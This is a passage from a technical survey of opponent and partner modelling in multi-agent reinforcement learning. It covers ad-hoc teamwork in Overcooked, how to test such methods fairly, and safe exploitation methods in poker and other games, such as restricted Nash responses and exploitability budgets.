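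The general network can serve as the reference because it takes the history of play as input, so its predictions adjust to the current partner. The agent makes the choice again at every time step.

Ni and colleagues tested the method with ten new partners in seven kitchens. It matched or beat a single response to the whole pool in six kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Picking a response at random did worse. In Counter Circuit, the method's lead grew as the training pool expanded from 5 to 75 partners, which fits the idea that a single response to a varied population is a compromise.

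The choice of response mattered more than what the networks predicted. When they predicted basic moves instead of tasks, the average score was only slightly lower, which is only weak evidence that the agent needed to infer goals specifically.

The comparison also favours the new method because a set of three responses would get three times as much training as a single one. Ni and colleagues list 40 million training steps for a response. The new partners were trained the same way as the old ones, and no people took part.

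### Estimating what a partner can do

A partner that never picks up onions may prefer other jobs or may be unable to pick them up. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to infer what a partner can do, because this knowledge should carry over to new tasks better than a record of the partner's moves. Their method, CE-CM, describes a partner by a list of capabilities, each marked yes or no.

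CE-CM estimates a partner's capabilities without a training population. After each task, it samples 500 possible lists of the partner's capabilities and plans how the two agents would have done the task under each one. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened, then assumes the partner has every capability that appears in more than half of them. The ego agent uses this estimate to plan the next task.

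In a simulated household with 20 possible capabilities, the estimate of which ones the partner had was almost perfect after five tasks. A baseline that assumed the partner could do everything never corrected its mistakes, and a baseline that counted only the capabilities already observed learned more slowly. Better estimates also reduced the share of actions that a fairly capable partner had to correct, from about 75% to under 30%.

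In a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, the estimates improved and the agent gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but the share of corrected actions hardly changed for two of the three types of partner. Several plans work about equally well in Overcooked, so knowing what a partner can do doesn't reveal which plan it will follow.

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 225 games by 15 people, with some of each player's actions disabled. People often departed from the single plan that CE-CM used for comparison, which led it to reject correct lists. A revised version compares each game with up to 50 plans per list. This cut the share of wrong capabilities from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27 for the three sets of disabled actions.

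On two of the sets, the revised method was only slightly more accurate than assuming that the person could do everything. Those sets disabled three capabilities out of ten, so that assumption would have given an error of 0.30, compared with the revised method's 0.29 and 0.27. The experiment also used recorded games, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have helped the agent work with these people.

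### What a fair test needs

The test opponents should be new to every part of the system, including any opponent model trained in advance, and should not be used to choose the settings. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, tries up to 140 combinations of settings for each algorithm and task, chooses the best one using a separate group of validation partners, and only then uses the test partners.

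A fair baseline needs memory, because an agent can learn to model its partner without a dedicated component. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent networks to earn reward in Overcooked. Partners differed in how fast they did two jobs, and the trained agent could decide which job its partner did. A simple classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the network's memory. It did much worse when the agent couldn't assign jobs and so had less reason to keep track of the speeds.

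In another experiment, the agent couldn't see its partner. Agents with memory that had trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups with new partners. Those with memory that had trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and agents without memory averaged 1.08. So when an opponent model receives the history and the baseline doesn't, gains that memory alone would have produced can be wrongly attributed to the modelling. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge this problem in their comparison, where only the opponent model received the full window of past observations.

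Remembering past play doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt to a new partner either. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two transformer methods that read long histories of play in Overcooked V2. The transformers learned from games with partners trained by reinforcement learning, and were then tested with hand-written partners. They often scored below random baselines and did not clearly improve over repeated episodes with the same partner.

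The baseline should also be as large as the agent with the model. Yang and colleagues enlarged GAMMA's network to about the size of PIP's, and its score fell from 163.3 to 145.8, so PIP's advantage is unlikely to come from size alone. But the enlarged GAMMA still used the ordinary generator, so its score should be compared with the 183.1 that the belief networks achieved with that generator, not with PIP's full 249.0.

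Finally, the experimenter should remove the inference and leave everything else unchanged. Retraining the agent without it measures its total contribution, including any effect on training. Replacing its output during play with realistic but uninformative values would show how much the trained agent relies on it.

*JaxAHT*, one of the more careful comparisons so far, gave LIAM, MeLIBA and a version of PPO with no explicit partner model the same amount of training, then tested five runs of each with new partners. In two foraging tasks, all three did about equally well. In a small version of Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than PPO in both kitchens tested, and LIAM did better than PPO in one.

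The experimenters suggest that modelling helped in Overcooked because the cooks take complementary roles, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to another. In the other games, the extra prediction task may have interfered with learning to earn reward. One of Yang and colleagues' controls fits this explanation. When they trained GAMMA's main network to also predict the partner's location and action, its score fell from 163.3 to 88.7. PIP avoids some of this conflict by training its belief networks separately from the part that chooses actions.

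## How can an agent act on an uncertain opponent model without being exploited?

An agent that plays the best response to its opponent model earns the most when the model is right but may lose heavily when the model is wrong. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent can instead play its equilibrium policy, which limits its losses but wins little from opponents that make mistakes. Most of the methods below search for a policy between these two.

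### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the agent models its opponent as the rock-heavy player from the first section. A simple compromise is to play paper with probability w and the equilibrium policy otherwise. This earns an average of 0.25w a round if the model is right and −w against an opponent that always plays scissors, which is the worst case. With w = 0.4, the agent gains 0.10 a round if the model is right and loses 0.40 in the worst case. If the worst case occurs whenever the model is wrong, the agent gains on average only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right.

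A weighted mixture earns less than the agent could get for the same risk. With w = 0.4, the agent still plays scissors 20% of the time, and scissors is the worst choice against a rock-heavy opponent. Playing paper 70% of the time and rock 30% has the same worst case but earns more against this opponent, 0.175.

| Policy | Against the modelled opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
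| Paper with weight 0.4, equilibrium otherwise | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 70% paper, 30% rock | +0.175 | −0.40 |
| Two thirds paper, one third rock | +0.167 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

A policy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. The ε-safe best response is the ε-safe policy that earns the most against the opponent model. McCracken and Bowling proposed aiming for this policy in 2004, but they applied the idea only to rock-paper-scissors, and finding the policy directly takes too much computation in large games.

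### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found an indirect way to compute such policies. They change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p in each hand and can otherwise play as it likes. The agent doesn't see which case applies. Its equilibrium policy in this modified game is a restricted Nash response, which solves

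max over π of [ p · u(π, model) + (1 − p) · min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

where u(π, σ) is the agent's average payoff when it plays π and the opponent plays σ.

In rock-paper-scissors, if p is below two thirds, the opponent can use its free rounds to cancel out the excess of rock, so the agent keeps to the equilibrium. If p is between two thirds and eight ninths, the agent plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Above eight ninths, it always plays paper.

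Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response, with ε equal to its own exploitability. A policy that was no more exploitable but earned more against the model would do at least as well when the opponent is free and better when the opponent follows the model, so it would earn more in the modified game. No such policy exists, because the restricted Nash response is already a best response in that game.

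They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em and computed the policies in a simplified version of the game. To build each model, they recorded an existing poker program's actions, typically over five million hands. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player that always folds loses 750. They chose p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game.

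| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, average over eight programs | Restricted response, average over eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |

The best responses did badly against almost every program they weren't built for. A60 is weak enough to lose 2,170 to the best response built against it, but it beat all six best responses built against other programs.

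A near-equilibrium player averaged 56 against the same eight programs, so a restricted response to an arbitrary opponent is not clearly better than equilibrium play. The gain comes from matching the response to the opponent. Johanson and colleagues therefore gave an agent four restricted responses to choose from during 1,000-hand matches. It mostly used whichever had earned the most so far. Against two programs developed independently by other teams, this agent won more than the near-equilibrium player, while an agent that chose among plain best responses did poorly.

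### Trusting the model where there is data

A restricted Nash response uses the same p everywhere, although an agent usually knows much more about some of its opponent's decisions than others. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) found that this makes the method overfit. With a model built from a million games, raising p improved results against the model but eventually worsened them against the real opponent. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable.

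Records of the opponent playing against itself were useless. They leave out every situation that the opponent avoids in such games, and for those situations the model defaulted to predicting that the opponent would always call.

The data-biased response sets a separate probability for each decision point I. With n(I) observations of the opponent acting there, the modified game forces it to follow the model with probability

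P(I) = P_max · n(I) / (n(I) + s)

If P_max and s are both 1, this probability is 0 for a decision the agent has never seen, so the agent plans for a worst-case opponent there. The probability rises to 50% after one observation and 90% after nine.

The constant s has a Bayesian meaning. A prior over the opponent's choices works like a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones. Johanson and Bowling prove that, with P_max at 1, the method finds the policy with the best guaranteed expected payoff across all priors worth up to s imaginary observations per decision. This protects the agent from a badly chosen prior but doesn't limit exploitability. Once n is large, the agent relies almost entirely on the model, so an opponent that changes after a long match can exploit the agent. A lower P_max reduces this risk.

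In limit hold'em, a version whose trust grew steadily over the first ten observations avoided all three problems. With 100 or 1,000 games it gained very little, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1. Self-play records were useful too, though less so than games against an opponent that never folds. Hidden cards were not a problem in these tests because the records showed both players' hands.

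### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Both methods accept some expected loss against a perfect adversary. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, instead require the agent to average at least the value of the game per round over the match, against any opponent. Their agent can still deviate from equilibrium if it risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

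One version of the method keeps an account k, which starts at zero:

1. Play the k-safe best response to the current model.
2. Observe the opponent's move and calculate what the agent's policy earns against that move on average.
3. Add this amount to k and subtract the value of the game.

Step 2 uses an average because an agent that risks points it won by luck can be exploited. Suppose an agent plays the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium in the first round. If it wins, it risks that point by playing paper in the second round, and otherwise it plays the equilibrium again. An opponent that expects this plays scissors after losing the first round. The agent's total is then 0 after a first-round win, 0 on average after a draw and −1 on average after a loss, so it loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

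In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move earns 0 on average against the equilibrium policy, even if the opponent always plays rock. An agent playing that policy therefore never builds up expected winnings that it could risk, so it can never safely start to exploit the opponent.

Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which always loses it half a point. If it forfeits once, k becomes 0.5, and the agent can play paper 75% of the time and rock 25%. If the opponent then plays scissors, k falls back to 0. If it plays rock, k rises to 1.25, and the agent can safely play paper 100% of the time.

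Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. Poker has many, such as folding an unbeatable hand. In Kuhn poker, their more aggressive safe methods won significantly more than an agent that only switched between equilibrium policies. Against strong adaptive opponents, all the safe methods did better than an unrestricted best response.

The method requires a known equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that for games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em, programs compute an equilibrium only for a simplified version of the game. They extend safe exploitation to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker standard called adaptation safety, under which adapting to an opponent must not make an agent more exploitable than it already was.

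### Checking a policy before playing it

An agent can also measure the exploitability of each new policy and refuse to play any that exceeds a budget. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use this approach in small poker and dice games. At set points in a match, their agent goes through four steps:

1. Group similar decisions and count the opponent's actions in each group. Keep only the differences from equilibrium play that are too large to be chance.
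2. Build a cautious model that uses the smallest deviation consistent with the data.
3. Compute restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. Calculate exactly how much a perfect adversary would win against each response, and play only one that is within the budget.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. The table shows results against 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em over 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The gains are averaged over the last fifth of the hands.

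| Method | Gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Mixture of equilibrium and best response, half each | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p = 0.5 throughout | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The mixture earned slightly more than Li and Huang's method, but its exploitability was over 13 times the budget, because its best-response half was extremely exploitable and mixing only halves that exploitability. The fixed restricted response also stayed within the budget, but nothing enforced this. On a smaller set of opponents, its exploitability exceeded the budget by 65% when p was raised to 0.7.

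Li and Huang also tested a deceptive opponent that first showed an obvious weakness and then switched to the best response against the agent. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

Because of this caution, the method captured less than a fifth of the available gain and is slow to detect small errors spread over many decisions. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires around 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations per group. Of 12 opponents with errors of this kind, the agent exploited one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

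The budget applies to each hand, so a perfect adversary could still win up to 120 chips on average over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee is that the agent's expected payoff over the whole match is at least the value of the game.

Calculating exploitability exactly is also feasible only in small games. In a game like Go, researchers can only train an adversary to look for weaknesses, and a policy that beats that adversary may still be exploitable.

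### Neural networks that adapt with caution

Deep-learning methods apply the same ideas in games too large to solve, usually without a guarantee on exploitability. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) introduces GSCU, which learns a vector for each training opponent's policy and trains one network to respond to any such vector. During play, GSCU keeps a posterior over the current opponent's vector. The resulting "greedy" policy tries to exploit the opponent, while a second, fixed policy plays conservatively.

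GSCU chooses between the two with an adversarial bandit algorithm. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, gets feedback only on the option it picked, and gradually favours those that have done best. The adversarial version has guarantees that don't assume payoffs follow a stable pattern. For standard algorithms of this kind, the total shortfall compared with always using the better option grows at most with about the square root of the number of games. Playing four times as many games can therefore double the total shortfall, which halves the average shortfall per game.

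If the conservative policy is an equilibrium, the average amount by which the agent falls short of the value of the game shrinks towards zero. But the agent can only discover that the greedy policy is failing by losing with it, which may be unacceptable in a short or high-stakes match.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, build caution into the opponent model instead. Ideally, they would start from an equilibrium prior, so that an agent with no data plays safely. Since they can't compute one, they train five policies for each side against each other and use the five opponents as a stand-in. The opponent model π̂ then minimises

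distance from the five opponents + λ₁ · error in predicting observed play − λ₂ · the model's own reward against the agent

The first term keeps the opponent model close to robust play, and the second fits it to the actual opponent. The third pushes the model toward strategies that expose weaknesses in the agent, and the agent trains against the model.

Shen and How tested this on two simulated robots. Two players each controlled part of a robot's body, with one rewarded for moving the robot forward and the other for moving it backward. The agent played ten episodes against an unfamiliar opponent that had trained to beat it. As the agent adapted, a second opponent kept training to exploit the changes.

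The table scores adaptation to the first opponent and robustness to the second. Scores are scaled so that an agent trained directly against the first opponent gets 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, while an agent trained only against the five robust opponents gets 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

| Opponent model | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
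|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the robust opponents | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the observed play | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without the reward term | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Without the robust opponents, the agent adapted somewhat better but became more exploitable than if it had trained directly against its first opponent. The full method achieved at least half of the possible adaptation and kept most of the robustness. But Shen and How chose λ₁ and λ₂ using results against these same two opponents, so the scores may overstate how well the method does against other opponents.

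Minimax training gives up adaptation altogether and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

Training against the worst possible opponent is the restricted Nash problem with p = 0, and in a two-player zero-sum game its exact solution is an equilibrium policy. Finding the worst opponent after every update would take far too long, so practical methods approximate it. Minimax deep deterministic policy gradient, from 2019, slightly changes the other agents' actions in the direction that hurts the learner most. This prepares the agent for small hostile changes, but not necessarily for a completely different strategy such as the ring attack in Go.

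### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, rely on the choice of training opponents to make a poker agent both adaptive and robust. Their agent reads the record of all earlier hands against the current opponent. One transformer summarises each hand, and a second combines the summaries. The agent trains against opponents from three pools:

- a league of its strongest past versions, which teaches solid play
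- a set of hand-written flawed players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds
- a wider collection of its own past versions, including weak ones

The table shows average winnings per hand against flawed players from training and against new ones. The last column shows the most that any policy could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium player | AlphaExploitem without history | AlphaExploitem | Best possible |
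|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc hold'em, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc hold'em, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the history from the agent at least halved its winnings in every case, so much of the gain comes from adapting during play. The agent won a smaller share of the best possible result against new opponents than against familiar ones. Its share fell from 72% to 60% in Leduc poker and from about 94% to half in Kuhn poker. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. In Leduc it did win slightly more from the new opponents, but there was also more to win from them.

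To check for a loss of robustness, Murgoci and colleagues played AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium player. In Leduc poker it came close to breaking even, as did a baseline trained only in the league. But this is a weak test of safety, since even an agent that always plays paper breaks even with the equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors. They didn't train an adversary against AlphaExploitem or calculate its exploitability, so the amount of robustness it gave up is unknown. Nearly all the flawed players followed fixed policies, so those players didn't try to mislead it.

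*StratFormer*, the transformer method mentioned earlier, did worse than equilibrium play against some opponents. It is trained towards the best response against opponents with large weaknesses and stays closer to equilibrium play against the rest. In Leduc hold'em, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium player over 12 opponents, but almost two thirds of the total gain came from one reckless opponent. Against a player that calls slightly too often, it did 0.171 big blinds a hand worse than the equilibrium player, probably because it bluffed a player that rarely folds. It also did 0.050 worse against an equilibrium opponent.

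### More than two players and shared interests

The guarantees in this section depend on having one opponent whose gains are the agent's losses. A third player is enough to break them.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. Choosing at random is an equilibrium in which everyone averages 0. Everyone choosing heads is another. If the agent chooses at random while the other two always choose heads, it is the odd one out half the time and loses a point a round on average, even though all three are playing policies from some equilibrium. No fixed policy can guarantee an average above −1, so to do better the agent has to predict what the others will choose.

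In games with partly shared interests, a worst-case calculation also assumes behaviour that may go against the other agent's own interests. For example, a driver who causes a crash to hurt another driver gets hurt too. Training against a partner that behaves this way can be useless, as with the cooks who blocked the plate dispenser.

Caution can also prevent cooperation that both agents want. Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 points each, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hare always gives 1 point. Hunting hares is the safe choice, but two cautious hunters earn 1 point each instead of 4. If the partner also learns from experience, an agent that never hunts stags gives it good reason to stop hunting them too, which then seems to justify the agent's caution.

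An agent can avoid this trap by taking a small risk early, as in the ten-round trust example. Over ten meetings, the agent loses at most 1 point by trying for a stag once, but its total rises from 10 to 40 if its partner always hunts stags. The attempt is worthwhile even if only one partner in 30 will hunt stags.

Some methods for games of this kind let the designer set the risk directly. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) combines the agent's confidence in its prediction with a safety margin, the amount the agent is willing to risk if the prediction is wrong. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) developed M-Qubed, a learning algorithm that balances cautious and optimistic tendencies with best responses to past play. They prove that it is secure in every repeated two-player matrix game, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best payoff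 it could guarantee by itself. In experiments, copies of M-Qubed also learned to cooperate with each other in many of these games.

In *Learning Generalizable Risk-sensitive Policies To Coordinate In Decentralized Multi-agent General-sum Games*, Liu, Guo and Fang (2022) reward agents for taking risks during training, so that they find cooperation that ordinary learners would miss. The agents also learn to infer the other player's type, because an uncooperative player could easily exploit a policy that takes risks with every partner.
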